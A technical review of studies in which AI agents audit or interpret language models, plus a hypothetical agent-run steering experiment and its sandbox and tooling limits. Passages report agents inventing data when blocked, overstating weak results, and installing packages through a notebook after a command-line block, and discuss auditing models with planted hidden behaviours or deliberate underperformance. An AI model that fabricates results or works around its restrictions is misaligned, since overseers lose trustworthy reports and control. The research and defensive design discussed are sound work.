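The comparison somewhat favours the black-box tools, which were no better than plain chat without the second model's prompts. The white-box tools had filters against noise but were run on generic prompts, and they might also improve with a scaffold that chose prompts to fit the agent's current hypothesis. However, the comparison may also favour the white-box tools, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. This may make these models easier to audit from the inside than a model that learned a bad behaviour in ordinary training. The main results also come from a single base model.

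White-box access has had clearer successes elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the fine-tuning topic significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did. This method requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside evaluator may not have. They also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

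### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that nobody planted, taken mostly from real user conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and misstated the range of its results in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named `a` and `b` instead, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled the model.

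An investigator agent, typically Claude Opus 4.6, finds such behaviours without white-box access and tests 5 to 15 edits of the prompt for each, at a cost of about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured outcomes to test a second agent, the predictor, which reads the transcript and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was at most 15. The investigator had considered even the edits without effect worth testing, so the predictor can't dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

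The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe an activation in free text). None of these tools improved on the transcript alone for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as predictors. The team also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also reports no clear gain for agents from tools such as activation oracles, and lists making them useful to agents as an open challenge.

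The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. The outputs nearly always described both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal relation in only 0.6 per cent of cases. In the sweater story, this would be like learning that the activations contain "pantry" and "Noah left" but not which one determines the answer.

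Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with audits of fine-tuned models, including AuditBench, where they say the same kinds of tools gave "clear uplift". But AuditBench's averages show a substantial gain on only one of its four groups of models. The proposed reason for the contrast is still plausible. A planted behaviour can leave a concept in the activations that stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the agent can already read.

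The test allowed only reading. It barred steering and activation patching because they would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. It therefore doesn't measure how well agents do when they can intervene, as most human researchers do to establish causes. The best possible score is also unknown. The team trained two Qwen models on the outcomes of such edits and then asked them about their own behaviour. Their AUROC, the chance that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one, was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. They may have found most of what the transcript can reveal, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

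Supporters of these tools often value them for suggesting hypotheses, which a prediction test does not measure. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour. But four cases are very few, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

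### Explaining circuits

A circuit is a group of attention heads and MLPs that together carry out a task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can explain what each component of a circuit does. The benchmark contains 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Each transformer is based on a short program, so the right explanation is known. One transformer, for example, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its MLP marks every "x", and its attention head averages the marks.

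The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe the activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes more code to test it by changing activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times in all. Finally, it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes it in words, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

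| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the descriptions and task summaries. To limit any bias towards the models' own answers, the team kept the lower of the two scores. The lower scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample. The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the tag "mapper", and an agent that always gave this answer would be right 44 per cent of the time.

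The agents made most of their mistakes when testing hypotheses, and few when proposing them. On a sample of 17 components, nearly all hypotheses from the three closed models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2 against 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed. The agents mixed up tensor shapes, misused library functions, and miscounted positions because of the special token at the start of a text.

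Khan and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same material in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. On 31 circuits, each set-up identified the task in 76.7 per cent of cases. But Claude Code changed an activation in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. An evaluation that grades only the task summary gives those last 16 runs the same credit as a proper experiment.

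The benchmark circuits have only two components on average, and the agent doesn't have to find them. A harder trial involved a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged the descriptions.

| Model behind the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

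Gemini had been the best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, but here it often treated a component as causing the answer when the component's activations only correlated with it. A causal test should catch this error. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's reversal shows that a good score on small built circuits may not carry over to a model trained on ordinary text.

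### Why agreement with published explanations can mislead

Circuits in ordinary language models have no program to check against, so evaluators often compare an agent's explanation with one that human experts published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits in GPT-2, Pythia 160M and LLaMA 7B. Their agent used Claude Opus 4.1 with a logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns through TransformerLens. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. For comparison, they gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass.

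The agent came fairly close to the experts, but showed no consistent advantage over the single pass. On closer inspection, Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust agreement as a measure:

- *The published explanation may be wrong or incomplete.* Earlier work had described one head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that rejects the label loses marks for being right.
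- *The agent may remember the answer.* One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asked about it without any experiments, Claude listed its heads by number together with their functions. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also recalled parts of it.
- *The agent may guess.* For a task about which object is in which box, Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one, also without experiments.
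- *The score ignores the research.* The agent designed new prompts to test its ideas and the single pass could not, but the comparison had no way to reward this.

Memorisation was hard to notice because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the circuit, mostly worded its explanations differently from the paper, and still made mistakes.

To find out whether the agent used its data at all, Haklay and colleagues spoiled the tool results step by step:

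result = (1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

Claude's accuracy fell sharply once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, which would not have happened if it had worked purely from memory. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that it could still read the pattern through the noise. A harness could run this control on any agent by altering what the tools return.

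They also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change little. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks (KQ), then separately those that determine what it passes on (OV), and compute

distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD measures how much the model's predictions change. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings of five circuits scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent beat the single pass on two circuits and lost on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs. The measure checks only the grouping. An agent could sort the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

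To reduce the chance that agents would answer from memory, Khan and colleagues left the well-known "Mary and John" circuit out of their benchmark. For the trial on Llama 3 8B, they chose a circuit published after the agents' reported training data ended. They also mention two related efforts. *The Story Is Not the Science* (Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that check interpretability findings against the underlying code, data and evidence. This addresses the neglect of process, since a correct conclusion without a supporting experiment should fail such a check. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (Bissell, Byun and Balsam, 2025) offers practical lessons about workflow from open-ended interpretability experiments run by agents.

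### Finding and naming features

SAE features raise a different problem, because a researcher may not know which of thousands to look at. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system for Gemma 2 models that finds candidate features and then explains them. To find features for Spanish, it runs Spanish and other prompts through the model, looks for features that are reliably more active on one group, and has a language model screen the candidates. Only 0.2 to 4 per cent survived. For five language families and for coding, mathematics and harmful content, these features responded more strongly to matching prompts than to random ones.

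A second agent explains a feature by starting from a one-shot label and repeatedly testing and revising it. For each version, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then scores the version on seven measures. One feature's label changed from knowledge of technology and troubleshooting to informal French in technology texts. For another feature, several unrelated explanations remained equally good, and the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning.

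The headline result compares the original label with up to four revised ones and counts how often a revised label ranks first.

| Model behind the agent | A revised label ranks first | Features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3% | 60 |

These figures are weak evidence of improvement. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four revised ones would rank first 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini is well below that rate, and the other two are close to it. The agent also chooses its revisions by looking at the same measures that later decide the winner. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original on fresh texts, or compare four revisions with four new one-shot labels. The French example shows that revision can correct a bad label, but the win rates don't show how often it does.

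### Poor tools, poor use and easy tasks

An agent may gain nothing from a white-box tool because the tool gives little information, because the agent uses it badly, or because the text alone is enough. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

The simplest control tests what the agent can infer from text alone by having it attempt the task without the tool, as in AuditBench and the prediction test of Karvonen and colleagues. HyVE has no run in which the agent sees only the input-output examples, so it is unclear how many of the 84 tasks an agent could identify that way. The four Claude Code runs that never loaded the model suggest that it could identify at least one.

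Testing the tool requires examining its output separately from the agent's final answer. An activation oracle needs particular care because it is itself a trained model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word and found that the oracles could become unable to report that word. An evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the subject model did not represent it. An oracle can also fail by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that text. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found this shortcut to be severe and widespread. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a useful check of whether an oracle's answers differ meaningfully when the activations come from the same tokens in different contexts.

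AuditBench has the best evidence that agents use tools poorly. While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues separately scored whether their outputs contained useful information, and some tools whose outputs did still failed to help the agent. The agent never called the text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. On document-trained models, the scaffolded version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours that the agent found in only about 15 per cent of runs with the plain version. Both versions used the same method, so most of the difference must come from how the agent used it.

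The white-box tools had similar problems. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, so the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering was harmful because the steered model often admitted to misconduct it did not engage in, and the agent spent its effort on these false leads.

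| Study | Control for text alone | Check on the tool | Check on the agent's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with chat only | Separate scoring of tool outputs | Black-box tools with and without scaffold |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Agent with transcript only | Search for causal statements in the outputs | Other agents, prompts and settings |
| Khan and colleagues | None | None | Ratings of test plans; code errors |
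| Haklay and colleagues | Recall without experiments | None | Noise in the results; single pass |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | None | None | One-shot label |

Only the first two studies address all three possibilities. In AuditBench, poor use of the tools explains part of the weak results. In the prediction test, poor use is less likely, because trying three strong models and a night of optimisation did not change the result. The missing causal statements suggest a problem with the tools, but they don't show whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it.

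Neither study reports a run with a perfect tool, in which the evaluator secretly replaces the tool's output with a correct statement in the same format. For the sweater story, the oracle's reply would be "Noah does not know that the sweater moved" whenever that was true. Such a run would show whether the agent failed because of the oracle's errors or would fail even with a better oracle.

### Which agents the studies tested

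Newer models might do better, but not equally on every task. Many of HyVE's failures were ordinary coding errors, which a model that codes better would avoid. In the prediction test, a stronger model would also infer more from the transcript, so its score could rise while the benefit of the tools stayed at zero. That test already used much stronger models than AuditBench, whose results all come from Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.1, the agent in the study of published circuits, is also older than the three closed models that ran HyVE.

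Repeating AuditBench with a stronger agent would be especially informative because Sheshadri and colleagues found many cases in which Haiku had the evidence but didn't follow it up. They note that the gap between having a tool and using it well may narrow as agents become more capable. The subject models, the agent's code and the evaluation framework are public, so another team could run this test without training any models.

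## One agent-run experiment, and where the harness falls short

Even a strong agent can run only the experiments its environment allows. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct causes false answers. The agent uses a closed model through an API, and Llama runs on the researcher's GPU. The results below are hypothetical.

### The design

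The agent writes 600 yes/no questions, such as "Is Lyon in France?", and keeps 400 that Llama answers correctly, because a wrong answer to a question Llama had already missed could come from ignorance. The right answer is "yes" for half of the 400. Each question has two versions, one asking for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The agent uses 200 questions for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test, and keeps both versions of a question in the same group.

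It then records the last prompt token's vector at five layers, trains a probe to tell the two versions apart, and normalizes the probe's weights w to get the direction u = w/|w|. It steers Llama by adding αu while the model answers the plain questions, which include no instruction to answer correctly or incorrectly.

The table shows who supplies what. Italics mark inferences from how the parts work, for which there is no documented example.

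| Step | Inspect with vLLM-Lens | nnsight | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build pairs | Sample and message formats | Nothing | Questions, pairs, groups |
| Capture activations | Chosen layers, all tokens | Any layer, any token | Selection and storage |
| Train the probe | Nothing | Can run the training code next to the model | The training code |
| Check held-out data | *A scorer can hold questions the agent never sees* | Nothing | A test in another format |
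| Steer | A vector added per request | Any change to an activation | Choice of layer and strength |
| Compare random vectors | *The same call, in the same batch* | *The same trace in a loop* | The vectors and the ranking |
| Measure side effects | More than 200 ready-made evaluations | Nothing | The steered configuration |
| Report | A log of calls and scores | The saved values | Origins of vectors, conclusions |

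### Where the experiment can go wrong

The probe will probably separate the two versions of the held-out questions almost perfectly, but it could do so just by detecting their different instructions, so the result is no evidence that it detects falsehood. The agent needs to test the probe in another format, such as role-play prompts in which a character has a reason to lie, with honest characters in the same format for comparison. If accuracy falls from 99 per cent to 60, the probe has mostly learned to detect the instruction.

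An agent can also test the wrong direction if the probe was trained on rescaled activations. Many researchers divide each entry of x by its standard deviation s before they train a probe. The probe's weights w then apply to the rescaled vector, and the matching direction in the residual stream is w/s, entry by entry. If the agent steers along w itself, it gets no error message, because w is still a valid vector.

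Suppose Llama gives 2 wrong answers to the 100 test questions without steering and 41 with it, while 19 random vectors of the same length give between 1 and 6. The direction produces more errors than any control, but this does not show that it makes the model answer falsely, because a damaged model that guesses would get about 50 wrong, as would one that always answers "no". Getting 83 wrong would be much better evidence, because a model can only miss that many yes/no questions if it still processes what the right answer is. Open questions, such as asking for the capital of Australia, would show whether the direction also produces false statements or only swaps "yes" and "no".

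The agent can also test the reverse by removing the direction while Llama follows the instruction to answer wrongly:

x ← x − (u·x)u

If removing u makes the answers correct, the wrong answers depended on u. The amount to subtract differs from token to token. nnsight can compute and subtract it in one line, but the documented options of vLLM-Lens only add a fixed vector. A LoRA adapter might work instead. Removing u from the output of a matrix W changes W by −u(uᵀW), which has rank one, so a rank-one adapter can represent it. This is an inference from the algebra that the agent would have to test, and it doesn't cover the token embeddings, which also write to the residual stream.

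Choosing among five layers and six strengths gives the agent 30 chances to find an effect. It should choose using the 100 questions reserved for settings, and use the test questions only once. To check for side effects, it can run a ready-made Inspect evaluation with and without the vector. A tool would probably have to start this evaluation as a separate Inspect run, and someone would then have to link its log to the main run's log.

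### A route from the sandbox to the GPU

Inspect normally runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated container, while Inspect itself and the model calls run outside it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, the container Inspect generates by default has no network access. The agent therefore cannot send requests to a vLLM server or install missing packages such as NumPy, so the researcher has to build an image that contains those packages.

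Opening the network is a poor fix because an agent that can reach the vLLM server directly can use everything the server offers, which may include writing files on it. Researchers can also easily open more of the network than they intended. A custom container configuration completely replaces the generated one, so a researcher who writes one to add a GPU also removes the setting that blocks the internet, unless they include it again.

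The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* documents a narrower route for agents such as Claude Code that run inside the sandbox. The researcher writes a tool that runs on the host, and Inspect offers it to the agent through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools). For this experiment, the tool could look like this:

```
@tool
def capture():
    async def execute(path: str, layers: list[int]) -> str:
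        """Capture the last prompt token for a file of prompts.

        Args:
            path: JSON list of prompts in the sandbox.
            layers: Layers to read.
        """
        text = await sandbox().read_file(path, user="agent")
        jobs = [last_token(p, layers) for p in json.loads(text)]
        return save_on_host(await asyncio.gather(*jobs))
    return execute
```

Here the researcher writes both `last_token`, which makes the vLLM-Lens request, and `save_on_host`, which stores the vectors and returns an ID. The `user` argument makes Inspect read the file with the agent's permissions. Without it, in a container whose default user is root, the agent could use the tool to read a file it is not allowed to open. The bridge and the vLLM-Lens provider are both documented, but it is an inference that they can be combined.

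The tool takes a file of prompts because the bridge lets each call that the agent's model proposes run only once, with exactly the arguments proposed. A script in the sandbox that loops over 800 prompts and calls the tool each time would fail. The researcher can switch this rule off with `require_proposal=False`, and has to for Codex CLI with most current GPT models, which call tools from scripts. Any approval policy then applies to the script but not to the individual calls it makes. With a batch tool, one approved call covers all 800 prompts. If the connection breaks during a long capture, the agent cannot simply repeat the call, so the tool should save its results before it replies.

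The bridge is simpler for plain-text questions. The researcher can map a name such as "subject" to the Llama model, and the agent then calls it like any other API model. It is unclear whether vLLM-Lens's steering and capture settings pass through the bridge, so a host tool is safer for those. The researcher should leave the grading model out of the mapping, since the agent can call every model in it.

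nnsight needs a different arrangement, because the agent's own code has to run in the process that holds Llama. A host tool that accepted this code would let the agent out of the sandbox. Inspect supports several containers per sample and internal networks between them, so one container could hold the GPU and the model and have no link to the outside. This too is an inference. It is also expensive, because Inspect gives every sample its own containers. Ten samples running at once would load ten copies of Llama, about 160 GB, where one shared vLLM server needs 16 GB. The researcher could use NDIF instead, but then the sandbox needs a connection to an outside service.

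### Where the tensors go

At 60 tokens per prompt, capturing five layers for 800 prompts produces 1.97 GB, because vLLM-Lens returns every token. The last tokens alone take 33 MB. Inspect's limits make even the smaller amount awkward to move:

- *Tool results.* The bridge cuts text results at 16 KB by default. One vector takes 11 KB as base64 and 61 KB as a list of decimals, so a tool can return one vector in the compact form and none in the readable one.
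- *Printed output.* Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of what a command prints, and still report success. The 33 MB of vectors become 44 MB of base64, so the first three-quarters would disappear without an error.
- *Files.* Inspect reads files of up to 100 MB from the sandbox and raises an error above that. The last-token file fits and the full capture does not.

The researcher can raise all three limits, but storing tensors by reference solves the problem better. The capture tool keeps the array on the host and returns a short record with an ID, the shape, the number format and a checksum. Later tools use the ID to refer to the array. Inspect has no documented store like this for tensors, so the researcher has to build one. To let the agent analyse the vectors with its own code, a tool can copy the 33 MB file into the sandbox.

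The same records can show where each result came from. The probe's record lists the activation file and the training questions, the vector's record identifies the probe, and the record for each steered answer lists the vector, layer and strength. If the agent finds a bug in its prompts, it can follow these links to find the affected results. Without the links, a file called `direction_final.pt` could have come from any of 30 attempts.

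Inspect can help with part of this. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a custom provider can return the raw request and reply with its normal output, and Inspect then adds them to the sample's transcript. For steering, the raw request contains the vector. For captures, this would also put the full activations back into the log, so the provider should first replace large tensors with their IDs.

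### Gradients, attention heads and version changes

If the direction passes these tests, the agent would next look for the attention heads that write it. It would compare each head's output with u, or use gradients to rank the heads and then test the best candidates. vLLM-Lens's documented options include neither head outputs nor gradients. nnsight provides both when it runs on Transformers, but it can't compute gradients when it runs on vLLM. The agent may therefore have to repeat the first half of the experiment in another library and show that the two libraries produce nearly the same activations before it can continue.

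Agents write much of their code from memory, so they may write it for an outdated version of a library, such as an older nnsight in which values were placeholders or an older Transformers in which a layer returned a tuple. Tool descriptions can also be out of date. OpenInterp lists its tool server as version 0.0.1 on a page that offers version 0.1.0 for download. The researcher should pin every version, including the sandbox image, because the name of Inspect's default image can refer to a different image after an update.

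If a hook does the wrong thing without crashing, the agent may report the faulty results. On every run, the tools can therefore compare the number of captured vectors with the number of tokens and measure how much steering changes the activations. If the captured vector at the steered layer does not change, the hook may have copied it before the steering vector was added. Checking the next layer will show whether steering took place. The tools can also confirm that steering with α = 0 leaves the answers unchanged apart from rounding, and that a vector with a known effect still produces it.

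If one of these checks fails, the tool should return an error instead of a result, so that the agent has no number to explain away. Neither Inspect nor the documented features of vLLM-Lens include such checks, so the researcher has to write them too.

### Documentation written for agents

Several projects now publish documentation for agents. Inspect has an `llms.txt` file, an index of the manual's pages with a short description of each. Meridian Labs generates these descriptions from the pages and lets an author write a separate one for language models. The UK AI Security Institute also provides the manual as one long text file.

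An agent planning this experiment would have got little help from the August 2025 version of the index, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect AI*. None of its descriptions mentioned activations or hidden states. The page on model providers explains how to get them, but the index's link to that page was missing the first letter of the address. The full guide is more useful because the agent can search it for "hidden_states".

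nnsight comes with CLAUDE.md, a guide for coding agents. TransformerLens has a similar file, but TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md* is for agents that contribute to the library and sends ordinary users to the README. Third parties write guides as well, and these can spread old habits. *nnsight remote interpretability*, a set of instructions that users can add to an agent, reads a GPT-2 layer with `output[0]`. An agent that copied this pattern to a current Llama model would capture only the first prompt in a batch.

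The developers of vLLM-Lens found that coding agents struggle to reason about vLLM's internals, which is partly why they published an account of their approach. They also found that agents can add new hooks to the plug-in relatively easily. Both can be true if adding a hook mostly means copying an existing one, while reasoning about vLLM means knowing which rows belong to which request and which GPU holds which heads. An agent may then write a hook that runs but reads the wrong rows, and be unable to tell. A good guide for agents would include a test for every example, so that the agent can check its own version. Inspect has a built-in tool that gives agents such guides, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools*.

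### Tool servers for activations

Some developers have built MCP tools that give agents access to activations. *chuk-mcp-lazarus* has 46 such tools, which cover most of this experiment. An agent can extract activations, train a probe, test it on held-out data, scan all layers, compute a steering vector and generate steered text. It can also attribute a prediction to individual heads, which vLLM-Lens cannot do. The server keeps a list of all trained probes and vectors and can save results under a named experiment. It requires a Mac with Apple silicon, and its tool list includes no comparison with random vectors, so the agent would have to add one.

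OpenInterp's server is at an early stage and has only seven tools, but one of them automatically runs controls by comparing a direction with random features, normalising the effect by control tokens and trying a range of strengths. Another tool starts a second agent to repeat a published experiment. The probe tool applies published probes but cannot train new ones, so an agent would have to fit the falsehood probe elsewhere. The model runs on the researcher's own machine or a rented one, usually behind a web tunnel that a sandbox without network access cannot reach.

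*NeuronScope* makes TransformerLens available through a tool server and returns results in a JSON format with a version number. The version number lets a program that compares two agents' results check whether both have the same format. *NeuronScope* can rank attention heads by their contribution to the predicted token, and neurons by how active they are at the last prompt token.

Inspect can connect to MCP servers, so an Inspect agent could use these tools today. Inspect would log each tool call and its result, but it probably wouldn't log Llama's own prompts and answers as model calls, because the server runs Llama outside Inspect.

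### A notebook and a GPU instead

The researcher could also leave the harness and give the agent a notebook on a machine with a GPU. *Seer Documentation* describes a framework that does this by renting a GPU from the cloud company Modal, loading the model and giving the agent a Jupyter notebook there. An A100 GPU costs about $1 to $2 an hour, and a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes. In one example, the agent investigates a model with a hidden preference by subtracting one text's activations from another's and steering with the difference, which is similar to the middle part of the falsehood experiment. Seer can hide the model's name from the agent so that the agent can't use it as a clue.

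In *You and Your Research Agent*, Goodfire describes giving agents access to a notebook as its biggest lesson from several months of agent-run interpretability work. In a notebook, the agent loads the model once and keeps it in memory, so it can fix a failed line and continue. A script has to load everything again. Agents working with scripts also tended to leave many near-identical files. Goodfire is reporting from experience and gives no measured comparison, but the advantage is plausible for this experiment, where the agent may revise its prompts, probe and steering code many times.

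In a notebook, the agent can also compute gradients, read attention scores, remove a direction, or do anything else Python allows, without waiting for someone to write a tool. For an 8B model on one GPU, a notebook is the faster way to explore.

Working with a model's internals from a notebook gets harder as models get larger. Anthropic built Garcon because there was no obvious way to extend hooks in a notebook to models that span several machines. Goodfire modified an inference server to collect 3 billion activations overnight from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. An agent could still send requests to such a server from a notebook, but it would then have the same limits on access as in a harness.

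The notebook can also be an unreliable record, because the agent can run cells out of order, overwrite results and delete failed attempts. The saved version may show one success and none of the 29 settings that failed. Goodfire reports that agents made up data when a bug blocked them, described weak results as "meaningful signal", and accepted a suspicious 100 per cent accuracy. Its researchers use a second agent to review the work, which helps only if the record still contains the failures. Inspect writes its log outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit it, and the log lists every approved capture and steering call.

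A notebook also weakens the restrictions on the agent. Goodfire saw agents install packages through the notebook after being blocked from installing them on the command line. Running the notebook inside a sandbox limits the damage. Seer has a stricter mode, in which the agent works on another machine and can call only the functions the researcher exposes. As with Inspect's host tools, the researcher gains control but has to write each function in advance. The functions also have to return JSON, so large tensors cause the same problem.

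The two approaches work well in sequence. The agent explores in a notebook and then submits a small file containing u, the layer, the strength and its code. An Inspect scorer loads the file, steers Llama on 100 questions the agent has never seen, runs the same 19 random vectors for every submission, and records the wrong answers. Two agents' results are comparable even if they worked in different libraries, provided u passes a short test that the notebook's library and vLLM agree. The vector for one layer takes 8 KB, so the storage limits don't matter. This sequence only suits experiments that end in something the scorer can run. A reader would still have to follow the notebook to assess an explanation of which heads write the direction and why.
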